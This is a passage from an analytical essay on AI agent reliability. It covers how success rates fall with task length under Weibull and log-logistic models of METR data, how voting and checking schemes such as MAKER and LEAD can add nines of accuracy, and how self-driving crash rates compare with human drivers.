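A Weibull curve adds one number, the shape parameter k, which lets the hazard rate change with length:

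P(success) = 2^(−(t / T₅₀)^k).

When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. When k is above 1, the rate rises over time, as it does for a machine part that wears out. When k is below 1, the rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next moment. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(k − 1), so at k = 0.6 it drops by about a quarter each time t doubles. The horizon at success rate s is T₅₀ × (ln s / ln 0.5)^(1/k).

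METR's own curve is the third. Statisticians call it log-logistic because it is logistic in the logarithm of the task length. In the same form as the others, it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^(β / ln 2)).

A slope of 0.6 gives an exponent of 0.87, and the hazard rate falls throughout for any exponent of 1 or less. METR's curve therefore also implies a falling hazard rate, although METR uses the curve to describe difficulty and makes no claim about when agents fail.

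The table applies the three formulas to an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours, METR's central estimate for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Log-logistic, β = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 3.9 hours | 2.4 hours | 1.8 hours |
| 90% | 1.8 hours | 57 minutes | 31 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 37 seconds |
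| 99.9% | 1 minute | 15 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The estimates of the time horizon differ by a factor of about 2 at 80 percent reliability and 17 at 99 percent. At high reliability, each further nine divides the horizon by 10 under constant hazard, by about 14 on the log-logistic curve and by 46 on the Weibull curve. If an agent's 50 percent horizon is 40 working hours, roughly the figure reported for GPT-6 Astra, its 99 percent horizon would be 35 minutes under constant hazard, 12 minutes on the log-logistic curve and 2 minutes on the Weibull curve.

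The choice of curve matters less for predicting when agents will reach a given task length at 99 percent reliability. If the horizons at every reliability level keep doubling at the same pace, the 99 percent horizon will reach any given length about six doublings after the 50 percent horizon under constant hazard, and about ten doublings after it on the Weibull curve. In 2025, when doublings took seven months, Ord put the delay at about four years. At 3.6 months per doubling, the delay would be a little under two years under constant hazard and about three years on the Weibull curve.

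### Why Ord changed his mind

The published horizons already suggested that the constant-hazard model overestimates success rates on short tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 percent horizon was somewhat shorter than the constant-hazard model predicts, though within the margin of error. The gap was much larger for Claude Opus 4.5, based on results reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

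| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon under constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min | at least 5 h 9 min |

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every model, by a statistically significant margin. The significance matters because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one, even if hazard is constant. Hamilton's result persuaded Ord to abandon constant hazard in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord reports that k clusters around 0.6 and has changed little as models improved. Hamilton gives a wider range for the leading models, from 0.6 to 0.9. An agent with a 12-hour horizon would have a 99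 percent horizon of 37 seconds at k = 0.6 and 6.5 minutes at k = 0.9.

Newer models have improved mainly through the other parameter, which stretches the curve without changing its shape. In the formula above, T₅₀ grows while k stays the same, so horizons at every success rate grow by the same factor. This agrees with METR's expectation about the trend at 99 percent, but the starting level is still unknown.

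For the people who attempted METR's tasks, k is about 0.37. Suppose an agent with k = 0.6 and a person with k = 0.37 both have a 50 percent horizon of two hours. On 16-hour tasks, the person succeeds 22 percent of the time and the agent 9 percent. On two-minute tasks, the person succeeds 86 percent of the time and the agent 94 percent. With the same 50 percent horizon, a lower k means a higher success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but a lower one on shorter tasks. Hamilton suggests that people may be better at correcting their errors. Ord had offered the same explanation in 2025, and had also suggested that k could be lower because the human results combine people of different ability, which would make the hazard rate appear to fall even if it were constant for each person.

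Claude Opus 4.5 had a long 50 percent horizon but a short 80 percent one. A low k, like that of humans, would have explained this, but its estimated k was similar to that of other agents. This puzzled Ord, who suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to settle the matter.

The data do not show whether the Weibull or the log-logistic curve is better either. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of 14 models, with the log-logistic slightly ahead overall. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. He says that its 99 percent horizon is one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic one, and concludes that horizons at 99 percent are very uncertain. The ratio is only about one-sixth in the table for a 12-hour horizon, because that table uses METR's average slope of 0.6. A slope of about 0.8 would give Ord's ratio.

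All three curves rise to 100 percent as task length approaches zero. Real agents may have a small chance of failing at any task, however short, for example by misreading the instructions. If that chance is 1 percent or more, no 99 percent horizon exists. The human results show how badly extrapolating to very short tasks can go wrong. The professionals had a 50 percent horizon of 1.5 hours and k = 0.37, which would put their 99 percent horizon at 0.06 seconds.

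The time a task takes a human may also be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in the range that matters here. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models with a flexible curve that does not require difficulty to rise evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and rose almost evenly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Two of the three estimates of a 12-hour agent's 99 percent horizon, 3.6 and 10 minutes, fall between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability could move that horizon across most of this range.

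### Falling across tasks, rising within them

These results don't necessarily contradict the laboratory tests in which agents became more error-prone as a run went on, because the two kinds of study compare different things. Serval followed one task from beginning to end, and in its ledger test the hazard rate for recognising duplicates rose almost sixfold. METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on longer ones, and those tasks differ in more than length.

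Suppose a suite has equal numbers of easy and hard tasks at every length, and the agent's hazard rate is constant within each kind. Its half-life is 16 hours on the easy tasks and one hour on the hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent hazard per hour since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 27% |
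| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 20% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 12% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 6% |
| 16 hours | 50% | practically 0 | 25% | 4% |

(The first row counts from zero.) The apparent hazard falls from 27 to 4 percent per hour, although the agent's hazard never falls during any individual task. At short lengths, most failures come from hard tasks. At eight hours and beyond, the agent almost never completes a hard task, so nearly all successes are on easy ones and the average hazard approaches the easy tasks' low rate.

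The apparent hazard can fall even if the true hazard rises within every task. With the same half-lives and a Weibull k of 1.2 for both kinds, the apparent hazard still drops from 26 to 5 percent per hour over this range. A k below 1 for a whole suite is therefore no evidence that agents get better at a task as they work on it.

Ord had raised this possibility in 2025, and METR's repeated runs support it. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on every run, all six results would have matched on only about 3 percent of the tasks. Whether GPT-5 would complete a two-hour task therefore depended mostly on which task it was given.

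The length of task that users can delegate at 99 percent reliability then depends on whether they can tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the example, the 99 percent horizon is 1.6 minutes for the mixed suite, 14 minutes for the easy tasks and 52 seconds for the hard ones. A user who could recognise the easy tasks in advance could give the same agent jobs almost nine times as long at the same risk.

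### Measuring agents against people

People also fail at long tasks, so some forecasters think a fixed success rate is a misleading measure of how close agents are to human ability. METR's curve for its paid professionals implies that they would complete only a few percent of month-long tasks. An agent could match them at that length and still fall far short of a month-long horizon at 50 percent reliability, let alone 99 percent.

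One proposal in an online discussion is to measure the longest task on which an agent is at least as reliable as those professionals. For GPT-5, that is about 4.5 hours, where both succeed about 36 percent of the time. The professionals' success curve falls more slowly as tasks get longer, so they do better on anything beyond that length. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months over a period in which METR's 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months. The proposer expects faster-than-exponential growth, because the task length at which the curves cross goes to infinity as an agent's curve becomes parallel to the human one.

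Such a measure can be unstable. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was almost parallel to the human one, and the two met at 444 billion minutes. The proposer warned against taking this figure literally. The horizon fell to 36 minutes when the proposer assumed that better-motivated people would complete half of all 16-hour tasks, instead of the 22 percent on METR's curve.

A critic replied that the slopes of the agents' curves showed no consistent trend, and that the very large figure for Opus 4.5 was partly due to its weak results on short tasks. The proposer conceded that the trend was noisy and that Opus 4.5 was somewhat less reliable than GPT-5 on short tasks, but maintained that it had caught up with the existing human results. Those results are a weak standard, since many of the human failures, according to METR, had causes that do not apply to AI models.

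Comparison with human performance is the more useful measure for forecasting when agents could replace people, but it is less useful to someone whose work requires 99 percent reliability. METR's logistic curves, extended to 99 percent, give GPT-5 a horizon of about half a minute and the professionals a horizon of under two seconds. An agent could therefore match these professionals on long tasks and still fall far short of 99 percent reliability.

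### Research work outside the test suite

METR's horizons apply to well-specified tasks, mostly in software, with answers that a program can check. Using results up to early 2025, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on benchmarks of visual computer use, where an agent operates a screen, than in software and reasoning. METR's November 2026 update also includes tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America reports that in one of these tasks, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who considered none of them useful.

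Google and OpenAI have published success rates for their own research work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay of November 2026, puts the 80 percent horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The essay estimates that projections from METR's benchmark are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure, and argues that the gap is growing. Part of the gap could come from how METR times its tasks, because an expert in the field may work up to ten times faster than the professionals METR hires.

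OpenAI's agents have still improved quickly. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. If an agent were equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length would square the success rate, so 46 percent on the shorter tasks would imply about 21 percent on the longer ones. The reported rate is well above that, as one would expect when some tasks are easy and others hard.

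A Weibull curve through the two October figures, using the midpoint of each range, has a shape parameter k of about 0.44. It gives an 80 percent horizon of about 10 minutes, close to the companies' figures, and a 99 percent horizon of half a second, which is less time than a person needs to read the request. Failures on tasks that short would have little to do with length and more to do with unclear instructions, broken tools and misunderstandings.

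## Can checking, voting and recovery supply the missing nines?

A system can be more reliable than the model inside it. Suppose that people or software around the model catch and repair a share d of its errors. Only the remaining share, 1 − d, can spoil a task, so the effective error rate per step is

(1 − p)(1 − d).

If a model is 99 percent accurate and a checker repairs 99 percent of its errors, the effective error rate is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, which is equivalent to 99.99 percent accuracy. Multiplying the two error rates adds their nines, so a model with two nines and a checker with two nines together reach four.

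### What a checker has to do

This formula assumes that every repair works. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, allow for a second attempt that can also fail. In their model, the effective error rate is

e(1 − q) + e × q × r,

where e is the error rate of the first attempt, q is the share of errors that the checker catches, and r is the chance that the retry fails too. The first term covers errors that the checker misses, and the second covers errors that it catches but the retry doesn't fix. The table applies the formula to a model that is 99 percent accurate.

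| Checker and retry | Effective error rate | Effective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checker catches 99% of errors, retry always works | 0.010% | 99.99% |
| Checker catches 99%, retry fails 1% of the time | 0.020% | 99.98% |
| Checker catches 99%, retry fails half the time | 0.505% | 99.5% |
| As in the first row, but one error in ten also misleads the checker | 0.109% | 99.9% |

The third row describes a real risk, because a step that went wrong once is more likely than average to be hard. In the fourth row, the checker shares some of the model's weaknesses, as it might if it is the same model with a different prompt. It still catches 99 percent of the errors it can recognise, but the system gains only one nine.

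Anchan and Sen also assume that the checker never turns a right answer into a wrong one. The more accurate the model is, the less often a checker can make this mistake and still be useful. A model that is 99 percent accurate produces 99 right steps for every wrong one, so a checker that spoiled one right step in a hundred would introduce almost as many errors as the model had made.

An error must also be noticeable. Models often failed when they rechecked their own running sums, but the model in Serval's ledger test recovered its count once an outside program supplied the true value. A good check therefore usually needs information that the original mistake did not affect, such as a database record or a program's output.

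Finally, an error must be repaired before the damage becomes permanent. Anyone can correct a wrong figure in a draft, but a deleted database may be gone for good. Sinha and colleagues recommend self-correction for tasks in which mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo. Where errors can be undone, recovery could matter a lot on long tasks. Hamilton suggests that recovery is why people's success rates fall more slowly than agents' as tasks get longer.

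### One vote for every move

Asking a model the same question several times can expose errors without a separate checker. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, built a system called MAKER on this idea. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, or at most 63 moves, and practically never with many more.

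MAKER calls the model separately for every move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of every disk, but no other history. The model replies with the next move and the resulting positions. Ordinary software discards any reply that is too long or in the wrong format. It collects replies until one answer has k more votes than any other, then passes the winning answer's positions to the next call.

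The effect of this vote is easy to calculate if the replies are independent. Let p be the chance that a reply is right, and suppose all wrong replies agree. This is the worst case, because wrong replies that differ would split their votes. The right answer's lead starts at zero. Each reply raises it by one with probability p or lowers it by one with probability 1 − p, and the vote ends when the lead reaches k or −k.

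Any sequence of votes that ends in a win for the right answer has exactly k more right votes than wrong ones. Turning every right vote into a wrong one, and every wrong vote into a right one, gives a sequence that ends in a loss. The winning sequence is more likely than this mirror image by a factor of (p / (1 − p))^k. Since every winning sequence has such a mirror image, the odds of winning are also (p / (1 − p))^k, which gives

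P(the right answer wins) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k).

Voting raises the odds of a single reply to the power k, so it multiplies the log-odds by k.

| Accuracy of one reply | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31% | 23% | 16% |
| 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 99.86% | 99.985% |
| 99% | 99.99% | 99.9999% | 99.999999% |

If each vote is 99 percent accurate, a lead of two votes gives about four nines and a lead of three about six. At 60 percent, the same leads achieve much less because the log-odds are only 0.41. At 50 percent, the log-odds are zero and voting changes nothing, and below that it makes the result worse.

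### What the votes cost

Each extra vote by which the winning answer must lead divides the error rate by roughly p / (1 − p), where p is the model's accuracy. At 99 percent accuracy this ratio is 99, so a lead of one more vote is enough for a task about 99 times as long. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, and the cost of the whole task grows in proportion to s ln s.

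The number of replies needed depends heavily on the model's starting accuracy. When the right answer almost always wins, a vote takes about k / (2p − 1) replies on average. The table shows what a 95 percent chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without an error would require, based on the formulas of Meyerson and colleagues.

| Accuracy of one reply | Lead required | Average replies per step |
|---|---|---|
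| 60% | 42 | 210 |
| 90% | 8 | 10 |
| 99% | 4 | 4.1 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 3.0 |

A model with three nines thus needs only about a quarter fewer replies than a model with two, so it would cost more overall if each reply cost twice as much. Meyerson and colleagues chose their model by comparing projected costs in this way. Among the proprietary models they considered, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors per step and gpt-4.1-nano had the lowest price per token, but gpt-4.1-mini had by far the lowest expected cost for the whole task.

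These costs also depend on voting after every step. If each call covered m steps, two replies would count as the same answer only if they matched at every step. The number of replies needed would then be about 1 / p^(m − 1) times as large, where p is the accuracy per step. At 99 percent accuracy, that factor is 2.7 for calls of 100 steps and about 23,000 for calls of 1,000.

### A million moves without an error

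Meyerson and colleagues ran MAKER on a puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without a separate thinking phase, and required a lead of three votes. They discarded replies longer than 750 tokens. MAKER completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

About one in a thousand single replies was wrong, so a run without voting would have contained about 1,000 errors. If errors are independent, requiring a lead of three votes gives at least a 95 percent chance of a perfect run when no more than about 0.36 percent of replies are wrong. MAKER's one success suggests that its error rate after voting was below about three per million moves, but one run can't establish how often it would succeed.

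The calculation depends on errors being independent, and Meyerson and colleagues checked this before the full run. They had gpt-4.1-mini answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice, and it got no step wrong both times. This rules out a model that always fails on the same steps, but it is a weak test for less consistent repetition. At one error per thousand replies, each pass would contain about ten errors. If one in five of them recurred in the second pass, the researchers would still have found no overlap about one time in seven.

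Errors in the full run showed some dependence. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves for which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced one or two at most. They found many more when they accepted very long replies and used software that tried to repair badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply reduced the number. Among replies longer than about 700 tokens, the error rate was around 10 percent, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive. These replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but they tended to occur on the same steps.

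Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt shows the three pegs as lists of numbers, with the top disk last. In the wrong replies that the paper reproduces, the model mistook the first number on one peg for the top disk, so it moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. These replies made the same illegal move but recorded the resulting positions differently, one with disk 13 at the start of the list and the other with it at the end. MAKER counted them as different answers, which split the votes for the mistake. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing when the researchers drew more replies afterwards.

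The puzzle suited the method unusually well. The prompt supplied the strategy, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. A few lines of code could follow this strategy. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to test how reliably a model can carry out instructions, not whether it can find a solution. Each move also had only one right answer, so software could count votes by looking for identical replies.

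In a preliminary experiment with less of this help, agents had to work out for themselves how to break up multiplications of two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. Other agents voted on both the proposed breakdowns and the answers. As the required number of votes increased, the success rate rose to 100 percent for five digits and 95 percent for six. This is some evidence that voting can help with planning too, though the plans were short and each multiplication has only one right answer.

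### Why voting did little for the running sum

Sinha and colleagues also tested voting on their running-sum task. They had Gemma 3 12B answer each turn several times and took the majority answer. To compare this fairly with having the model write out its working, they drew enough answers to use the same number of tokens. Voting improved the results only slightly, and did not match either written working or a larger model that answered directly.

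Both systems voted at every turn, so voting more often doesn't explain MAKER's success. In the running-sum test, every answer continued the same long conversation, including any earlier mistakes that had won their vote. Those mistakes could mislead all the new answers at once, through the self-conditioning described earlier. MAKER instead started each call afresh with only the current positions and the last move. Its model also wrote out its reasoning before each move, whereas Gemma had to answer immediately. Answers to the same prompt probably share a mistake more often when the model doesn't reason first. Neither experiment varied these conditions separately, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

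Anchan and Sen tested fresh starts without voting. They had OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reconcile a ledger, either as one agent or as a series of agents that each handled five steps and then wrote a summary for the next. They measured how accuracy fell with context length and with each handover, and predicted from this that the series would do better on ledgers of more than about 10 steps. The series did do better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They did not test shorter ledgers, where they predicted that the single agent would do better.

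Starting afresh at every step is not always best, because summaries can lose information. In Anchan and Sen's model, when accuracy falls steadily with context length, the best number of steps per agent on a long task grows with the square root of the loss from a handover. In the Towers of Hanoi, the next agent needs only a short list of positions and the last move, so a handover loses almost nothing and one step per agent makes sense.

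### Mistakes that win the vote

Voting fails on a step where the most likely reply is wrong. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of n pieces swap places along a row. The shortest solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 when n is 12. As in MAKER, the prompt supplied the strategy, each call produced one move, and an answer needed a lead of three votes to win. Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious replies.

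OpenAI's o4-mini was nearly always right on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side, it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. A typical mistake was to leave out one piece when copying a long row of identical letters. Voting raised the success rate from 14 to 76 percent with 11 pieces a side, but only from 0 to 16 percent with 12. This was hard to predict from the average error rate per step, because one move that the model consistently gets wrong is enough to ruin every run.

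The paper's remedy, also called LEAD, makes the steps less isolated from one another. When replies about the next move disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and LEAD counts votes across these overlapping predictions. This helps because a step can be easier in the middle of a reply than at the start. In a puzzle with 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2's accuracy on its hardest move was 50 percent when the prediction began at that move, 74 percent when it began one move earlier and 100 percent two moves earlier.

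LEAD raised o4-mini's success rate with 12 pieces a side to 56 percent, and reached 76 percent with 13, where voting on isolated moves failed. It used about 7 million tokens per solution at that size, compared with 1.5 million for the simpler vote. It still relied on disagreement between replies to detect errors. In the largest puzzles, the replies sometimes agreed on a wrong move, so Pushkin and Abbé had to draw up to 70 votes per move to make a false consensus less likely.

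A better notation for the problem might help more than extra votes. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the pieces so that the model no longer has to copy long runs of the same letter. The disks in the Towers of Hanoi are already numbered, which may partly explain why errors on that puzzle were spread so evenly.

Anchan and Sen calculate how far shared errors limit voting. In their simplest case, all the replies to a question are copies of a single draw with probability ρ, and are independent otherwise. However many votes the system collects, its error rate cannot fall below

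ρ(1 − p).

This is the recovery formula with 1 − ρ as the largest share of errors that voting can remove. If a model is 99 percent accurate and a tenth of its errors are shared in this way, voting can add at most one nine. Voting can add two only if no more than one error in a hundred is shared. MAKER had to meet a much stricter condition, because even one of its roughly 1,000 expected errors would probably have spoiled the run if it had recurred in most replies. A test on 10,000 steps would probably have missed such an error.

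The limit on voting is different if wrong answers vary. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), the accuracy of a vote among many replies from one model approaches the share of questions on which the right answer is the most common one. The right answer can win with well under half the votes if the rest are split among different wrong answers. This helped slightly at step 10,241.

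### Voting on less orderly work

Some designers simply assume that errors are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), which describes a similar scheme of small steps and votes for business use, justifies the assumption by giving each call a different random seed and temperature (a setting that controls how much replies vary). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) disagrees, reporting from a mathematics competition that a model with the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the seed. It estimates the number of independent votes that N correlated votes are worth as

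N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is now the average correlation between errors. With a correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 votes, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. Telling the attempts to use different strategies, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, did not solve the problem.

Another option is to have different models vote. Pushkin and Abbé found that the models they tested had trouble with largely different moves, so a mixed group might have outvoted each member's mistakes. The evidence from less artificial questions is discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, substantially more so among accurate models and among those with the same developer or underlying architecture. If this continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger proportion of those errors will be shared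 and therefore harder to remove by voting.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent correctly. Weaker models' votes counted as much as stronger models' votes, which would lower the vote's accuracy in any case. But when models got a question wrong, they also chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so a checker that could always recognise the right answer among the 15 would have cut the best model's errors from 9.5 to 1.6 percent. That is less than the tenfold cut needed to add one nine.

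Disagreement among agents can at least show which answers to check. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026), three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up how 1,499 forecasting questions had turned out. They disagreed on 131, and Claude Opus 4.5, as the tiebreaker, overruled the majority in 26 percent of those cases. But most agents had trouble with websites that required filling in a form or clicking to load data. If all three fail to get data from the same database, they may agree on a wrong answer that never goes to the tiebreaker.

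A system can also examine the reasons behind a disagreement. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a method that finds where several lines of reasoning diverge and has a model compare the evidence on each side, so a minority with better evidence can win. This is closer to checking than to voting, and it depends on the model's ability to recognise the better argument.

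Votes are also harder to count when the work is less orderly. Two correct programs or two sound contract clauses seldom match word for word, so something has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a language model could do this, but then counting the votes would introduce errors too.

John von Neumann studied this difficulty in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1956), a paper on building dependable machines from parts that sometimes fail. He considered a component that takes three copies of a signal and outputs the majority value, but gives the opposite of the correct output with probability ε. If each incoming copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the output is wrong with probability

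ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

Repeating the vote in stage after stage controls errors only if ε is below one-sixth. Above that threshold, the voting components add errors faster than they remove them, and the signal eventually becomes no more reliable than a coin toss. Even below the threshold, the error rate of any single output cannot fall below ε. With components that fail 1 percent of the time, the output error rate settles at about 1.03 percent. Von Neumann proposed carrying each signal on a large bundle of wires and reading the value from the bundle as a whole. This can make the chance of misreading the value as small as desired, provided there are enough wires, failures are independent and the components are reliable enough.

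*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) addresses the same question for networks of language models and treats MAKER as an example of reliable design, but its theory covers only missing answers, not confidently wrong ones. MAKER avoided von Neumann's limit because ordinary software counted its votes with almost no errors. If a language model compared the answers instead and misjudged the result of one vote in a hundred, each step would be limited to about two nines, however many replies the system collected.

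## What have further nines made possible in driving?

Further nines have let Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, take the driver out of the car. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo reports that they had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on similar streets. Driving is a useful test of the value of further nines because people already drive very reliably and governments have long counted their crashes.

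### How reliable human drivers are

American drivers had 6,180,241 police-reported crashes in 2024, of which 36,297 were fatal, according to *Quick Facts 2024* from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The crashes killed 39,254 people, or 1.19 for every 100 million miles driven, which implies a distance of about 3.3 trillion miles. The National Safety Council, a non-profit, lists NHTSA's estimates of injury crashes and of the vehicles involved. Dividing the distance by each count gives the human standard, in miles driven per crash or per vehicle involved.

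| Event, United States, 2024 | Miles driven per crash | Miles driven per vehicle involved |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 530,000 | 300,000 |
| Injury crash | 2.0 million | 1.1 million |
| Fatal crash | 91 million | 59 million |

The last column is the right one to compare with a self-driving fleet, because a collision between two cars counts once in the national total but involves two drivers. At the rate in that column, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would be in a police-reported crash about once in 30 years. But drivers don't report many minor crashes. The National Safety Council estimates that there are 13.1 million crashes, including unreported ones, or one per 250,000 miles.

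One person died for every 84 million miles driven in 2024, or about 1.19 per 100 million miles. The rate fell to an estimated 1.10 in 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). NHTSA projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026 in *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026).

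The average driver avoids a police-reported crash on 99.9997 percent of miles, which is about five and a half nines of reliability. For fatal crashes, the figure is nearly eight nines.

One rough estimate expresses human reliability per decision, assuming one death per 100 million miles and 100 decisions per mile. That makes 10 billion decisions for each fatal error, so drivers avoid a fatal error in 99.99999999 percent of decisions, which is ten nines (the original prints eleven). For comparison, the estimate gives about 99.997 percent for a very good text-generating model of the time.

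The death rate in this estimate is about right, but nobody has counted the decisions. At 10 per mile the result would be nine nines, and at 1,000 it would be eleven. The estimate also counts only errors that kill, and most driving errors do no harm because the driver brakes in time, someone else makes room, or nothing is in the way. If one mistake in 1,000 led to a police-reported crash, drivers would make a mistake about every 530 miles, or once in 53,000 decisions. That is between four and five nines, only slightly better than the text generator. The other five or so nines would come from recovery, from roads and cars that limit the harm from mistakes, and from luck. The one in 1,000 figure is a guess too, but it illustrates how a self-driving car could match human safety without ten nines of accuracy in its decisions.

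### When the driver can leave

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a car running Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving, in which the car drives itself without a human within a defined area and set of conditions. In simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan, the car crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver.

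Such a car would still complete 97 percent of ten-mile trips without a crash. The table shows how further nines would affect a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 taxis that each drive 200 miles a day with nobody to intervene.

| Miles per crash | Ten-mile trips without a crash | Crashes in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 96.7% | 667 a day |
| 30,000 | 99.97% | 7 a day |
| 300,000 (average human driver) | 99.997% | 2 every three days |
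| 3,000,000 | 99.9997% | 1 every 15 days |

Going from 300 to 30,000 miles per crash adds two nines and would spare a safety driver nearly all the emergencies. But the company would still have to pay that driver for every hour, because without one its cars would crash ten times as often as human-driven cars. One more nine would make the cars crash no more often than the average human driver. That would raise the share of trips without a crash by only 0.03 percentage points, but the company could then stop paying for a safety driver.

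A demonstration can't show which side of this threshold a car is on. A car that crashed every 300 miles on average would still complete a ten-mile ride perfectly 97 times in 100. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, remembers a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, but Waymo did not open a driverless service to the public until 2020. He thinks each nine takes about the same work.

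The threshold applies to emergencies, in which someone must take over at once. In other situations the car can't handle, it can stop and signal a remote operator, who can serve many cars. Suppose a taxi averages 15 miles an hour and each request takes two minutes. If it needs help every five miles, one operator can serve about ten cars, and if it needs help every 50 miles, about 100. Labour costs for this kind of help fall steadily as the car improves.

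The public may also tolerate self-driving cars only if they are safer than the average human driver. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) describes two crashes that helped to shut down whole programmes. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. Later, a car from Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Neither crash is much evidence of its fleet's average risk, but each did its company far more harm than an ordinary crash would have.

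Once Waymo could run cars without drivers, its service grew quickly, from 74,000 driverless miles in 2020 to about 40 million in 2024 and about 50 million in the second quarter of 2026 alone. But removing the driver does not guarantee a profit. In October 2025, Karpathy still considered Waymo's service uneconomical because of the cost of building, running and maintaining the cars.

### Waymo's record

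Waymo's *Safety Impact* compares crash rates per million miles in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta with a human benchmark for the same areas. The intervals are calculated from Waymo's counts of about 183, 80 and 3 crashes, assuming the human benchmark is exact.

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
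| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
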